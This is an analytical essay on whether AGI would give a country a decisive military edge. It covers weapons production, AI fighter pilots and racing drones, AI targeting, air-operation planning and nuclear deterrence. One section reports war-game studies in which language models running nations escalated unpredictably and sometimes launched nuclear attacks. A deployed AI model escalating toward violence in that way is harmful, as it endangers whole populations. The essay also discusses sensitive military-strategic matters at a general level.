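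A part that makes up little of a robot's cost can still be hard to replace. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), Denain and Rivière of Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends, counted the parts that go into robots. Cameras and batteries are plentiful, but precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb, are scarce. If every suitable reducer made today went into humanoid robots, manufacturers could build about 500,000 a year. That is about thirty times the 2025 output of about 16,000, but too few for an economy that needs tens of millions. Denain and Rivière think reducer production could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged, because it requires neither clean rooms nor the extreme precision of chipmaking.

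### Factories and a thousand small decisions

Fearon's objection, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, concerns people and institutions more than materials. Even if AGI works out how to make drone swarms fight extremely well, somebody still has to turn the idea into factories, production processes and "a thousand tiny policy decisions", and the armed forces then face thousands more before they can use the swarms. The people making these decisions want different things, and many know something that the others don't, so a more intelligent adviser can't settle questions such as which town should get the factory.

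American munitions programmes provide many examples of trouble manufacturing familiar weapons. Armies have fired 155-millimetre artillery shells since before the First World War, and the US Army spent $469 million on a plant in Mesquite, Texas, to make parts for them. Two years after construction, the plant had not produced a single metal shell part, according to CBS News' *Defense watchdog finds new 155mm artillery plant failed to produce parts* (2026). Peck's *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production* (2026) reports that such problems have disrupted the Army's plans to increase shell output.

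The Army's new 120mm tank shell has done no better. Its contractor had delivered 1.5 percent of the quantity due between 2021 and 2026, according to a federal watchdog's findings reported in Peck (2026), *Production delays snag the US Army’s new 120mm tank shell*. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded that the Defense Department has no overall plan linking production and funding to what the forces need (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*).

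Delays like these would matter much more in an economy that doubled every year. A country that lost two years, as the Army did at Mesquite, would have a quarter of its rival's output. Organisation would also affect the doubling time. If two equal countries started on the same day, and one doubled its output every 12 months while the other took 15, the faster one would be producing twice as much after five years. Fearon's objection therefore becomes more important if Binder is right about the speed of growth.

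Fearon suggests that the most important military question about AGI may be which country uses it to make its defence industry radically more efficient. He thinks this depends more on the quality of a country's government and society than on its AI.

Full automation would weaken part of Fearon's argument, because a factory without staff has fewer people to coordinate. Gubrud imagined a war machine that a government could order into action "without delay or resistance". Governments would still have to deal with landowners, voters, generals and budget committees, but frightened governments have overruled all of them before. Binder expects regulation to slow the build-out without stopping it, because any country that allowed it would soon be far richer than those that did not. This prediction is less certain than his arithmetic. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the economic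 arguments, considered objections including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found that high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted.

### Weapons and robots in production now

Human workers have sometimes increased weapons output faster than Binder's automated economy would. Denain and Rivière calculate that American tank production doubled about every five and a half months during the Second World War. Fighter aircraft production doubled about every eight months. The United States did this partly by converting its limited number of car factories. American and European shell production has doubled about every 16 months since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

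Ukraine's drone industry has grown faster than that. President Zelensky met with scepticism when he first promised a million drones a year. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that by July 2026 he put annual output at 10 million and the target at 20 million. Most of these are presumably small and cheap. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) gives an average output of 300 long-range drones a day, or about 110,000 a year.

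Official purchases have also risen steeply. Ukraine's defence ministry announced in October 2026 that its procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) presents the increase as production in its headline, but the figures count one agency's orders and deliveries. The ministry credited the increase partly to support from foreign partners.

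Deliveries that grow 3.7-fold in a year double in a little over six months. That would put Ukraine between the bottom two rows of the table, but the formula doesn't apply here because drones do not build drone factories. As with American tanks, the growth depends on workers, money and parts from elsewhere, and it will slow when any of them runs short.

Industrial robots are a better guide to how close production is to expanding by itself, and their numbers are growing slowly. Daily Guardian's *Global industrial robot use doubles in a decade* reports figures from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. Factories installed 542,076 robots in 2024, and the number in use rose 9 percent to about 4.66 million. At that rate the number doubles every eight years, and a six-month lead amounts to about 4 percent more robots.

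No country yet has an arms industry that can expand without people, who still install, program and repair these robots and build the plants that make them. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories capable of making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 40,000 construction workers, then 40,000 to 120,000 staff to run them. They leave robots that build robots for later study, because the effect would become large only once many capable robots were at work. If robots became able to do most manual jobs at the end of 2027, they think makers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

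The formula also assumes that the rivals start equal, and in factory automation they do not. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) puts the number of robots in Chinese factories at around 2 million and China's share of yearly installations at 54 percent, or about 290,000 robots based on the 2024 total. American installations rose 11 percent in 2025 but reached only 38,000, according to the federation's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). Robot installations are only a rough measure of industrial capacity, but if the two countries' starting capacities differed by the same ratio and each could double its output every year, the United States would need a lead of almost three years to draw level.

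## AI in the planning and conduct of war

Armed forces use AI for three tasks in war: controlling vehicles and weapons, finding and choosing targets, and planning operations. AI has outperformed people most clearly at controlling vehicles, because developers can train a program on millions of simulated attempts at a manoeuvre, each of which succeeds or fails within seconds. Nobody can practise a whole campaign this way, because it happens once, lasts for months and can fail for reasons unrelated to the plan.

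Most of the systems in these tests are specialised programs and fall far short of AGI. They are still relevant because AGI could use such programs or write better ones.

### Flying fighter aircraft

An AI pilot receives its own aircraft's speed, height and direction, and what its sensors detect of the enemy. It sends commands to the engine and control surfaces many times a second, and may also signal to a person when to fire. It tends to fail when the real aircraft, sensors or enemy behave differently from those in its training.

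In the best-known test, in August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, examined whether AI could learn dogfighting, or close-range air combat. *AlphaDogfight Trials* describes how AI programs fought one another in a simulator before the winner fought a human. According to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the event, a program from the defence contractor Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. War on the Rocks' *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (2023), which gives the score as 15–0, reports that the program won by firing while the two aircraft were flying straight at each other, a shot that air forces ban in training because of the risk of a collision. The AI discovered this tactic without being programmed to use it.

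The simulator made the task easier for the AI by supplying the opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft has to estimate from imperfect sensors, and by removing the risk of death in a collision. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) adds that the programs had not yet learned to follow safety guidelines, whereas the human had obeyed them for a whole career. This difference probably explains some of the winning margin. But an air force might well accept head-on attacks by an uncrewed aircraft, so the tactic could also be useful in a real war.

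DARPA and the US Air Force then put AI in the X-62A, a modified F-16 with a safety pilot aboard. DARPA (2023) reported that early flights against simulated enemies produced no major problems but differed in some ways from the simulations. Later in 2023, the aircraft flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA called these the first such tests in the air (*ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace*, 2024). According to Edwards Air Force Base, the team reached this point less than a year after first installing the AI and changed more than 100,000 lines of software in that time. The AI never broke the human norms for safe flight, according to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense. DARPA announced no scores, so the public can't compare these fights with the 5–0 result in the simulator.

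In April 2026 the X-62A, under AI control, used live data from an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts against a T-38 jet in eight flights. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that earlier tests had relied more on simulated information about the target. Three months later DARPA (2026) announced that AI had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a kit that lets the pilot hand control to the AI with a switch. The programme's manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well such AI would perform in the confusion of a real war, and how far anyone could trust it.

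Sweden has tested AI at longer range, where pilots fire missiles at aircraft they can't see. In 2025 Centaur, an AI program made by the company Helsing, flew a Gripen E fighter against an older Gripen with a human pilot. The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* reports that Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and told its pilot when to fire simulated missiles. By November 2026 the Gripen's maker, Saab, had flown its own AI in similar trials, according to Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*. Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026), in *FQ-44A Fury*, reports that two uncrewed American FQ-44A Fury aircraft flew coordinated combat manoeuvres under AI control on 26 October. These announcements establish that AI can fly real fighters through combat manoeuvres, but not how often it would beat a good pilot, because none of them included a count of wins and losses.

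### Racing drones

Drone races provide public results of a kind that air forces keep secret. In April 2025, AI drones raced human champions in a hall in Abu Dhabi, over two laps of a track with 11 gates, each 1.5 metres wide. The humans flew by watching video from their drones. Each AI drone used only one camera, its motion sensors and its onboard computer.

Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues built the winner at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands and describe it in *MonoRace* (2026). One neural network picks out the gates in the camera image, and the software estimates the drone's position by combining this with a model of how the drone moves. A second, very small network turns the estimate into motor commands 500 times a second. This network learned to fly in a simulator that kept varying the drone's properties, such as the strength of its motors, so that it could cope when the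 real drone did not match the model.

The Delft drone beat three world champions in a row. It finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59, while the fastest human time in the knockout rounds was 19.14. The results don't include finishing times for the three pilots it beat, or for the drone in the final, so the head-to-head margins are unknown. At least two other AI drones lost to humans in the quarter-finals without recording a time.

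Bahnam and colleagues also found that their faster controllers were less reliable. Their most reliable one succeeded on about 88 percent of 43 flights, and most of its mishaps came from hardware or development problems. An army could tolerate that failure rate in a cheap single-use drone, but no air force would accept it in a fighter.

At the next championship, in January 2026, a human pilot, Minchan Kim of South Korea, beat an AI drone from another team, TII Racing, by five heats to four. Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* describes how Kim often let the faster drone lead, flew cleanly and waited for it to crash. In the last heat, the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. A TII researcher said unfamiliar lighting can disrupt a drone's camera and a nearby drone can disturb its sensors. When four AI drones raced one another on the same day, only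 one completed the track.

A few weeks later, Bunker and Bunker (2026), in *AI Racing Drone Beats Human Controlled FPV Racing Drones on Aerial Racetrack*, called the 2025 result an overlooked "AlphaGo moment" with implications for war, comparing it to the 2016 defeat of a champion Go player by Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program. The comparison holds better for flying than for combat. AI can steer a small drone faster than the best human pilots, which would help it hit a moving vehicle. But a racing drone is given the size and position of every gate in advance, while an enemy tries to hide its vehicles. The drones in Abu Dhabi also had trouble with changing light and other drones nearby, both of which are normal on a battlefield.

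### Choosing targets in Ukraine and Iran

AI used to find targets, rather than to steer weapons towards them, takes in satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted radio signals and old intelligence files. It produces a list of things that may be worth attacking, with their locations, and sometimes ranks them or suggests a weapon for each. It can mistake a decoy for a tank, or identify a building correctly but miss that its use has changed since the last report. Even a small error rate produces many mistakes when the list is long. If 98 percent of the entries are right, a list of 50 contains one mistake and a list of 1,000 contains 20.

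In Ukraine, AI mostly helps with the last stage of an attack. A pilot flies a small drone by radio and watches its video, but jamming often cuts the link just before impact. To get around this, the pilot marks a target on the screen, and AI software tracks it and steers the drone the rest of the way. Smoke, trees or a similar vehicle nearby can make the software lose the target or follow the wrong one. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person has chosen the target.

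Drones have changed the war in Ukraine, but it is hard to say how much of the change is due to AI. Both sides have also built many more drones, trained more pilots and connected some drones to their operators by optical fibre, which radio jamming does not affect. Any of these would increase the number of hits. To measure AI's contribution, an army would have to send out similar drones with and without the software, against similar targets in similar conditions. Armies at war seldom do this, and any that do have good reasons not to publish the results.

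The United States used AI for targeting on a larger scale in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Its Maven system, made by the American company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers select targets. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children.

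The cause is in dispute. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision.

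These accounts could all be true. Software can work as its makers intended and still pass on an old record that describes a school as a military building, and the person who approves the strike can have too little time to check that record. One officer reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each. Many officers presumably shared the work, so the real figure was higher, but nobody has published it. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether a slower process would have caught the mistake.

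The number of targets also does not measure what AI added, because it depends partly on how many aircraft and missiles were available and how many targets planners had chosen before the war. In 1991 the United States and its allies flew more than a thousand sorties on the first day of the Gulf War without anything like Maven. A fair comparison would need a second staff working on the same war without AI, and a count of how many of each staff's strikes hit the right target.

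### Planning an air operation

The US Air Force has made that sort of comparison for planning, though only in exercises. A planning system takes in the commander's aim, the available aircraft and weapons, their fuel, the enemy's positions and the weather. It produces what officers call courses of action, each setting out who goes where, with what and when. The system may leave out something important or wrongly predict how the enemy will respond.

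In 2025 the Air Force held three experiments called DASH, in which software teams built planning tools and officers compared them with the usual methods. In the second, human staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, roughly 400 times the rate. But some of the AI's plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the mistakes were subtle, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) likens them to choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The teams had only two weeks to write their software. Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* reports that the tools were about as accurate as humans, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations in one case from 70 percent to more than 90.

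Checking AI's plans for subtle mistakes can use up the time that AI saves. If an officer needs two minutes for each of the ten plans, checking takes 20 minutes, longer than the human staff took to write their three plans.

The third experiment, in September 2025, produced a much better result. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the AI tools took less than a minute and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable. Humans typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. If these figures held up in war, officers could reasonably check a sample of the plans instead of every one.

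However, the Air Force compared the best of several tools with typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) notes that Air Force training does not usually cover this kind of scenario, so the officers may have done worse than they would on familiar problems. The simulation also could not fully include weather, so organisers had to announce its effects themselves. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI's answers as "about 80% solutions" that gave officers a starting point.

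The time saved by faster planning is also a small part of a long operation. Suppose a strike takes 19 minutes to plan, 11 minutes to approve and 60 minutes to fly. Planning in one minute cuts the total from 90 minutes to 72. This could be decisive against a missile launcher that moves every 80 minutes, but would make no difference to a strike on a bridge. A campaign consists of thousands of such operations over months, along with decisions about which to attempt, and the DASH experiments did not test those.

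### War games played by language models

Researchers have put language models in charge of countries, but only in games. Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, created eight imaginary nations, each run by a copy of the same model. Each turn, the copies chose from a list of actions ranging from negotiations to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in games that began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated at times, often in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model launched nuclear weapons.

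This study reached readers in the Chinese armed forces. In January 2025 their official newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025). Rong and Hu are members of China's National Defense University, and one of them had designed the army's first large computer war-gaming system. They mention that models "suddenly launched nuclear attacks" even from a neutral starting point, and they question whether AGI should have the authority to fire.

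The study is a good reason not to let a 2023 chatbot command an army, but it's weaker evidence about AGI. Later models are far more capable, though greater capability doesn't guarantee restraint. No human teams played the same game, so nobody knows whether people would have escalated less. The game also scored only how far the nations escalated, so it did not test whether a model can win a war.

### Whether smarter decisions win wars

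The claim that AGI would dominate in battle assumes that the side making better decisions usually wins. The political scientist Alex Weisiger disputes this in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an essay for Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Weisiger accepts that AGI would bring real military advantages, but argues that intelligence and speed both have limits against a competent enemy.

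One limit on intelligence is that an enemy can choose to be unpredictable. Suppose an attacker can advance in the north or the south, and the defender has enough reserves to defend only one. The table gives invented probabilities that the attack succeeds.

| | Reserves in the north | Reserves in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in the north | 30% | 80% |
| Attack in the south | 80% | 30% |

If an AI can predict which side the attacker will choose, it can put the reserves in the right place every time and hold the attacker's chance of success to 30 percent. But an attacker who chooses by tossing a coin succeeds 55 percent of the time, whichever side the defender reinforces. More intelligence doesn't help the defender, because the attacker's choice involves no reasoning to work out. Game theorists call this kind of random choice a mixed strategy. Fearon makes the same point in his chapter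 in Kreps and colleagues, where he imagines a general who tosses coins in private. AGI could predict the result of the toss only with detailed physical information that it would not have.

Randomising an attack plan removes the advantage of guessing it in advance, but this protection lasts only until the orders go out. Once tanks start to move, a defender with good surveillance can see where they are going, and AGI could help it see and react sooner. If AI allowed the defender to shift misplaced reserves in time in half the cases where its first guess was wrong, the attacker's chance of winning would fall from 55 to about 43 percent. AI could also improve the odds within each battle, for example by aiming artillery better.

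Fearon's other objection is that some of the information needed to predict a war's outcome isn't available to anyone. Wars depend on so many interactions that an AI can't calculate the outcome, and too few wars are alike to provide test data for estimating the odds. AGI might forecast wars better than human analysts, but a government would have trouble telling whether its forecasts were better or badly misleading. The DASH organisers could judge whether a plan was viable because experts know how far an aircraft can fly on a full tank, but experts have no such way to check a forecast that the enemy's government will give up after three weeks.

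Weisiger's historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940. Germany persuaded the Allies that its main attack would come through the Low Countries, then sent its tanks through the Ardennes forest. French and British generals could have cut off and surrounded the attackers if they had understood the plan sooner, though it is now famous as a brilliant one. Weisiger argues that AGI might find the best available plan, but that the plan would still be a gamble. He also expects the first military AGI to have blind spots that a determined enemy could exploit, much as Kim waited for the drone to hit a gate.

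Rong and Hu likewise think that AGI would reduce miscalculation without removing uncertainty. They warn of a thicker "artificial intelligence fog", because AGI is hard to understand and armies have no experience with it. They also suggest that accurate predictions might make leaders overconfident and tempt them into desperate gambles. Better intelligence could then cause a war that a less confident government would have avoided.

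Some military writers think that lessons from past wars would not apply. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Ben Zweibelson calls AGI the ultimate asymmetric weapon and describes a "phantasmal war" that humans could neither follow nor understand. In his opening scenario, an American and a Chinese AGI destroy each other, along with nearly all advanced technology, within hours. Zweibelson may be right that people would not understand a superintelligence's methods, but he doesn't explain how either system gets past the obstacles that Fearon and Weisiger describe. For example, Weisiger points out that AGI has no reliable way into a computer disconnected from all outside networks.

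### Whether faster decisions win wars

AGI's speed could matter in war even where its intelligence doesn't help. Weisiger accepts that AGI might coordinate swarms of drones that overwhelm local defences, or watch a battlefield so thoroughly that nothing on it could hide, but he argues that the enemy would respond. In Ukraine, both sides answered drones with complicated jammers and simple netting. Any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's first target, and few systems survive for long against a well-armed opponent.

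An army that fights faster also uses up its equipment faster. Suppose it has 100,000 drones in storage, uses 5,000 a day and receives 1,000 a day from its factories. After 25 days it can use only the 1,000 that arrive each day, however quickly its AI makes decisions. Weisiger concludes that the rate of resupply would limit what AGI could achieve in battle. This limit would matter much less to a country whose factories could double their output every year.

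Weisiger's argument about countermeasures depends on the enemy having time to develop them. Ukraine and Russia could adapt because their war has lasted for years. AI might shorten the time needed to adapt for one side only. The team preparing the X-62A for its dogfights sometimes revised the flight-control software within a day. An army that could rewrite the tactics of its whole drone fleet every night might stay ahead of an enemy that needed a month for each response, even without faster drones. New tactics would not help, however, against a physical countermeasure such as a net that stops every drone of that size.

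The size of the advantage would also depend on the opponent. Weisiger expects AGI to widen the gap between modern armies and those unprepared for modern war, a gap already visible in the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. He expects a smaller gain against an advanced army without AGI, partly because ordinary AI would already supply much of the speed. The DASH tools and the Delft drone support this view, since both were much faster than people and neither was AGI.

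Winning battles may not be enough to control a country. The United States failed to impose the governments it wanted on Afghanistan and Iraq, and not for lack of military power. Weisiger doubts that AGI could write propaganda good enough to make people act against their own core interests. He thinks a population might resist harder if it suspected that every friendly message came from the invader's AI.

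### Attack and defence in conventional war

If both sides had AGI, the result would depend partly on whether it helped attackers or defenders more. Fearon guesses that it would help defenders, at least on land. AGI would make targets easier to find and hit, and troops advancing across open ground are easier to find than troops in prepared positions. Drones already seem to favor defenders in this way, and he suggests that mines under a defender's control could add to the effect. Weisiger also expects well-supplied defensive positions to become even harder to break.

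Rong and Hu expect the opposite. They write that AGI would make autonomous weapons so fast, and let them attack in such large swarms, that they would be strong in attack and hard to defend against. The best defence would then be to strike first, which is the condition for crisis instability. They give no example or calculation to support this. Their essay appeared in a forum for military debate, so it is evidence of what some senior Chinese officers think about, not of official policy.

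The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different kinds of attack. Fearon's argument is about taking territory, which requires people or machines to cross the ground. A swarm that attacks an airfield, a port or a power station doesn't have to hold it afterwards, and an airfield can't be hidden or moved. In 2025 Ukraine attacked military airfields with drones it had smuggled deep into Russia, but the raid gained it no land. AGI could make sudden attacks on fixed targets more dangerous while making invasions harder.

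A war over Taiwan would involve both. Fearon notes that American bases and ships in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and that better targeting could help China disable them at the start of an attack. The invasion fleet would then have to cross the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, within reach of whatever sensors and missiles the defenders had left. Fearon thinks the defenders could protect many of their missiles by moving and hiding them, as nuclear powers do with their launchers. This takes time to arrange, so which side adapted first could matter a good deal.

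AI could also discourage attacks by making armies less sure of their own equipment. If each side suspects that the other has hacked its computers, neither can be confident that a complicated operation will work. Fearon thinks this could make war slightly less likely, since the side that moves first usually has the more complicated operation.

That effect depends on both sides having similar abilities. Fearon allows that if only one side's AGI could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling the enemy's communications, that side's conventional forces could gain greatly, at least briefly. He doesn't know whether this is realistic. He also points to Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, as a precedent for what the first country to exploit AGI might do. Countries without nuclear weapons would be most at risk from such a lead, while Fearon expects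 a nuclear power to lose marginal territory at most.

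## Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and 2 percent of China's. The American and South Korean economies together are about a thousand times larger than North Korea's, yet neither country can safely invade it or make it give up its nuclear weapons. Fearon, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, points out that before 1945 such a state would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. An army could once protect the cities behind it until it was defeated. Nuclear missiles can reach those cities without getting past the army first, so a state that is losing on the battlefield can still destroy its enemy's cities.

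Even a large military lead from AGI might not be decisive against a nuclear-armed state. Fearon compares wars between great powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win such an auction if it cares more about the outcome. Kim Jong Un, for example, presumably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

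Deterrence protects only what a state would plausibly risk nuclear war for. Goldstein and Salib (2025) note in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that America's arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. They conclude that if the United States lost the race to AGI but kept its deterrent, it could still defend its own territory, though it could no longer police the world. An advantage would be decisive only if it overcame a rival's nuclear forces. Hendrycks and colleagues call such an advantage a "strategic monopoly", and one that leaves those forces intact "subnuclear dominance".

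### The case for a decisive advantage

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than ten years, and he thinks the result would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents". He thinks a lead of one to three years could be enough, or a few months if there is an intelligence explosion. His main historical example is the Gulf War, which is evidence only about conventional battles because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

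Aschenbrenner supports the nuclear part of his claim with a list of possible inventions. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would slip into enemy territory and sabotage its nuclear forces. Robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He doesn't estimate how often any of these would fail. Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar list more cautiously, and add that nobody can yet foresee some of the weapons that might undermine stability.

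*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out what has to be true for the first state with superintelligence to gain a decisive military advantage. Superintelligence would have to increase military capability very suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual gains. It would also have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. These conditions depend on each other, since a rival with enough time can repair a weakened deterrent. The paper accepts them only for the sake of argument, to show that a race would be dangerous even if they held.

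An attacker could try to destroy the enemy's weapons before launch, shoot down the missiles in flight, or block the launch order. It would probably combine all three.

### Finding launchers and submarines

Nuclear weapons are hardest to find when they are on submarines. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that the ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, radar barely penetrates seawater, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with one another underwater.

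AI could help find submarines by combining many weak signals. Sonar might pick up a faint sound, a magnetic detector might sense the steel hull, and satellite radar might spot a slight wake on the surface. None of these would prove much alone, but together they could narrow the search. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, proposes large fleets of radar satellites, plus satellites that use laser pulses to detect submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Pimpale accepts that satellites would only glimpse a submarine now and then, so underwater drones would have to follow it the rest of the time.

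The submarine's owner could respond without having equally good AI. It could jam the sensors, play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its submarines close to home, where its own forces can destroy foreign drones. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy navy could follow them. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick that works through many such countermeasures and concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least 20 years. An attacker has to find all the submarines at once, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads.

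Mobile launchers, the large missile-carrying trucks that China and Russia rely on heavily, look more vulnerable. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and picking out a known type of vehicle from many images is the kind of work AI does well. In most public studies, the attacker fires nuclear weapons at the whole area where a launcher might be, so narrowing that area would also reduce the number of warheads needed.

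That area grows quickly with the launcher's speed. Suppose a satellite sees a truck-mounted launcher 20 minutes before a warhead can arrive. At 30 kilometres per hour, the truck could be anywhere within 10 kilometres when the warhead lands, an area of about 310 square kilometres. At 60 kilometres per hour, the area is four times larger, though it grows less if the truck has to stay on a few roads. The owner can also hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, or move the real ones in short bursts at night and under cloud. In a crisis, it could shoot down the satellites.

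Missile silos are fixed and their locations are known, but a defender with warning can choose to launch the missiles before the attacker's warheads land.

Fearon's main reply is that sensors, communications, missiles and people would all have to work as intended, in thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse under real conditions. Some equipment failures might be tolerable, but he doesn't see how even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success. A worried state could also hide weapons on the seabed, in remote orbits or inside the attacker's own country.

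### Too much data for any computer

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, goes further in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), arguing that a defender can make combining sensor data too hard for any computer. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, explains the argument in a review, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025).

False data is part of the difficulty. A sensor may be faulty, or an enemy agent may have planted a report. To decide which data to ignore, an analyst needs a theory about what the enemy is doing, and more data of the same doubtful quality can't confirm that theory.

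The other part is the number of possible explanations. If sensors report 30 objects, each of which could be a launcher or a decoy, there are 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. Each extra object doubles that number, so a computer that checks every combination would have to be about a thousand times faster to handle ten more objects in the same time. Good software can often avoid checking them all, for example by ruling out those in which a truck would have had to cross a river with no bridge. Geist argues that in the worst case no such shortcut would make the calculation fast enough to be useful.

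Lin points out that the proof covers only the worst case, that real battlefields may be easier, and that computers can often find an approximate answer quickly when an exact one would take centuries. These limits matter less for a disarming strike than for ordinary war, because the defender will try to create something close to the worst case, and an approximate list that misses two launchers out of 200 may be useless to the attacker. The defender can also test its decoys against its own launchers, while the attacker has to guess what the decoys are.

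A more serious problem for Geist is that an attacker might avoid the calculation. It could have a drone follow each submarine out of port instead of searching the ocean, or hack the defender's own record of its launchers' positions instead of looking for them with satellites. Computational complexity wouldn't prevent either attack, so the defender would have to guard its ports and computers.

AI could also create false signals. *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Karadeniz's (2025) review of Geist's book, highlights Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", which would deliberately confuse an enemy. Hendrycks and colleagues include such machines in their list of superweapons, because an attacker could use them to hide its preparations. But the side with launchers to hide probably gains more, because it only has to spoil part of the nearly complete picture that an attacker needs.

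### Near-perfect missile defence

A defence against long-range missiles has to detect the launch, track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them, all in under 30 minutes. AI could predict their paths better, help distinguish warheads from decoys, and perhaps help engineers design lighter and cheaper interceptors. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders reportedly stopped 99 percent. If that rate held against 300 nuclear missiles, three would still get through.

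Even that comparison understates the difficulty of missile defense, because Israel is small and most of the rockets its Iron Dome system intercepts are short-range. Winter-Levy estimates that an American system that might block North Korea's long-range missiles could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and that system would not stop an arsenal as large as Russia's.

Fearon thinks missile defence is even harder than a disarming strike. A state retaliating against a country with missile defences can use hypersonic missiles that change course at random, or weapons that travel partly in orbit and arrive from an unexpected direction. It can add decoys, which are often much cheaper than the interceptors needed to stop them. If it fears that AI could take over the radio links to its missiles, it can program the missiles before launch and cut the links, though it could not then recall them.

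A perfect defence against missiles would still leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean by itself, and Fearon thinks American missile defence is part of the reason. Smugglers bring large amounts of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and a small nuclear weapon might get in the same way. AI might improve border searches a great deal, but to be safe, a government would have to be sure the searches had missed nothing.

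Goldstein and Salib suggest that a state facing destruction could threaten to explode a large nuclear stockpile on its own soil, which might put enough smoke into the atmosphere to ruin the world's climate. No missile defence could prevent this, because the weapons would not need to be delivered. But carrying out the threat would also kill the people making it, so a rival might well not believe it.

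### Disabling command systems

An attacker could also prevent the order to use the weapons instead of attacking the weapons themselves. The American command system has more than 150 component systems, including satellites that detect the heat of a launch, radars, aircraft and bunkers. AI would not help much against a bunker 700 metres underground, because the attacker already knows where it is and can't destroy it. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to make a difference, and the hardest to assess.

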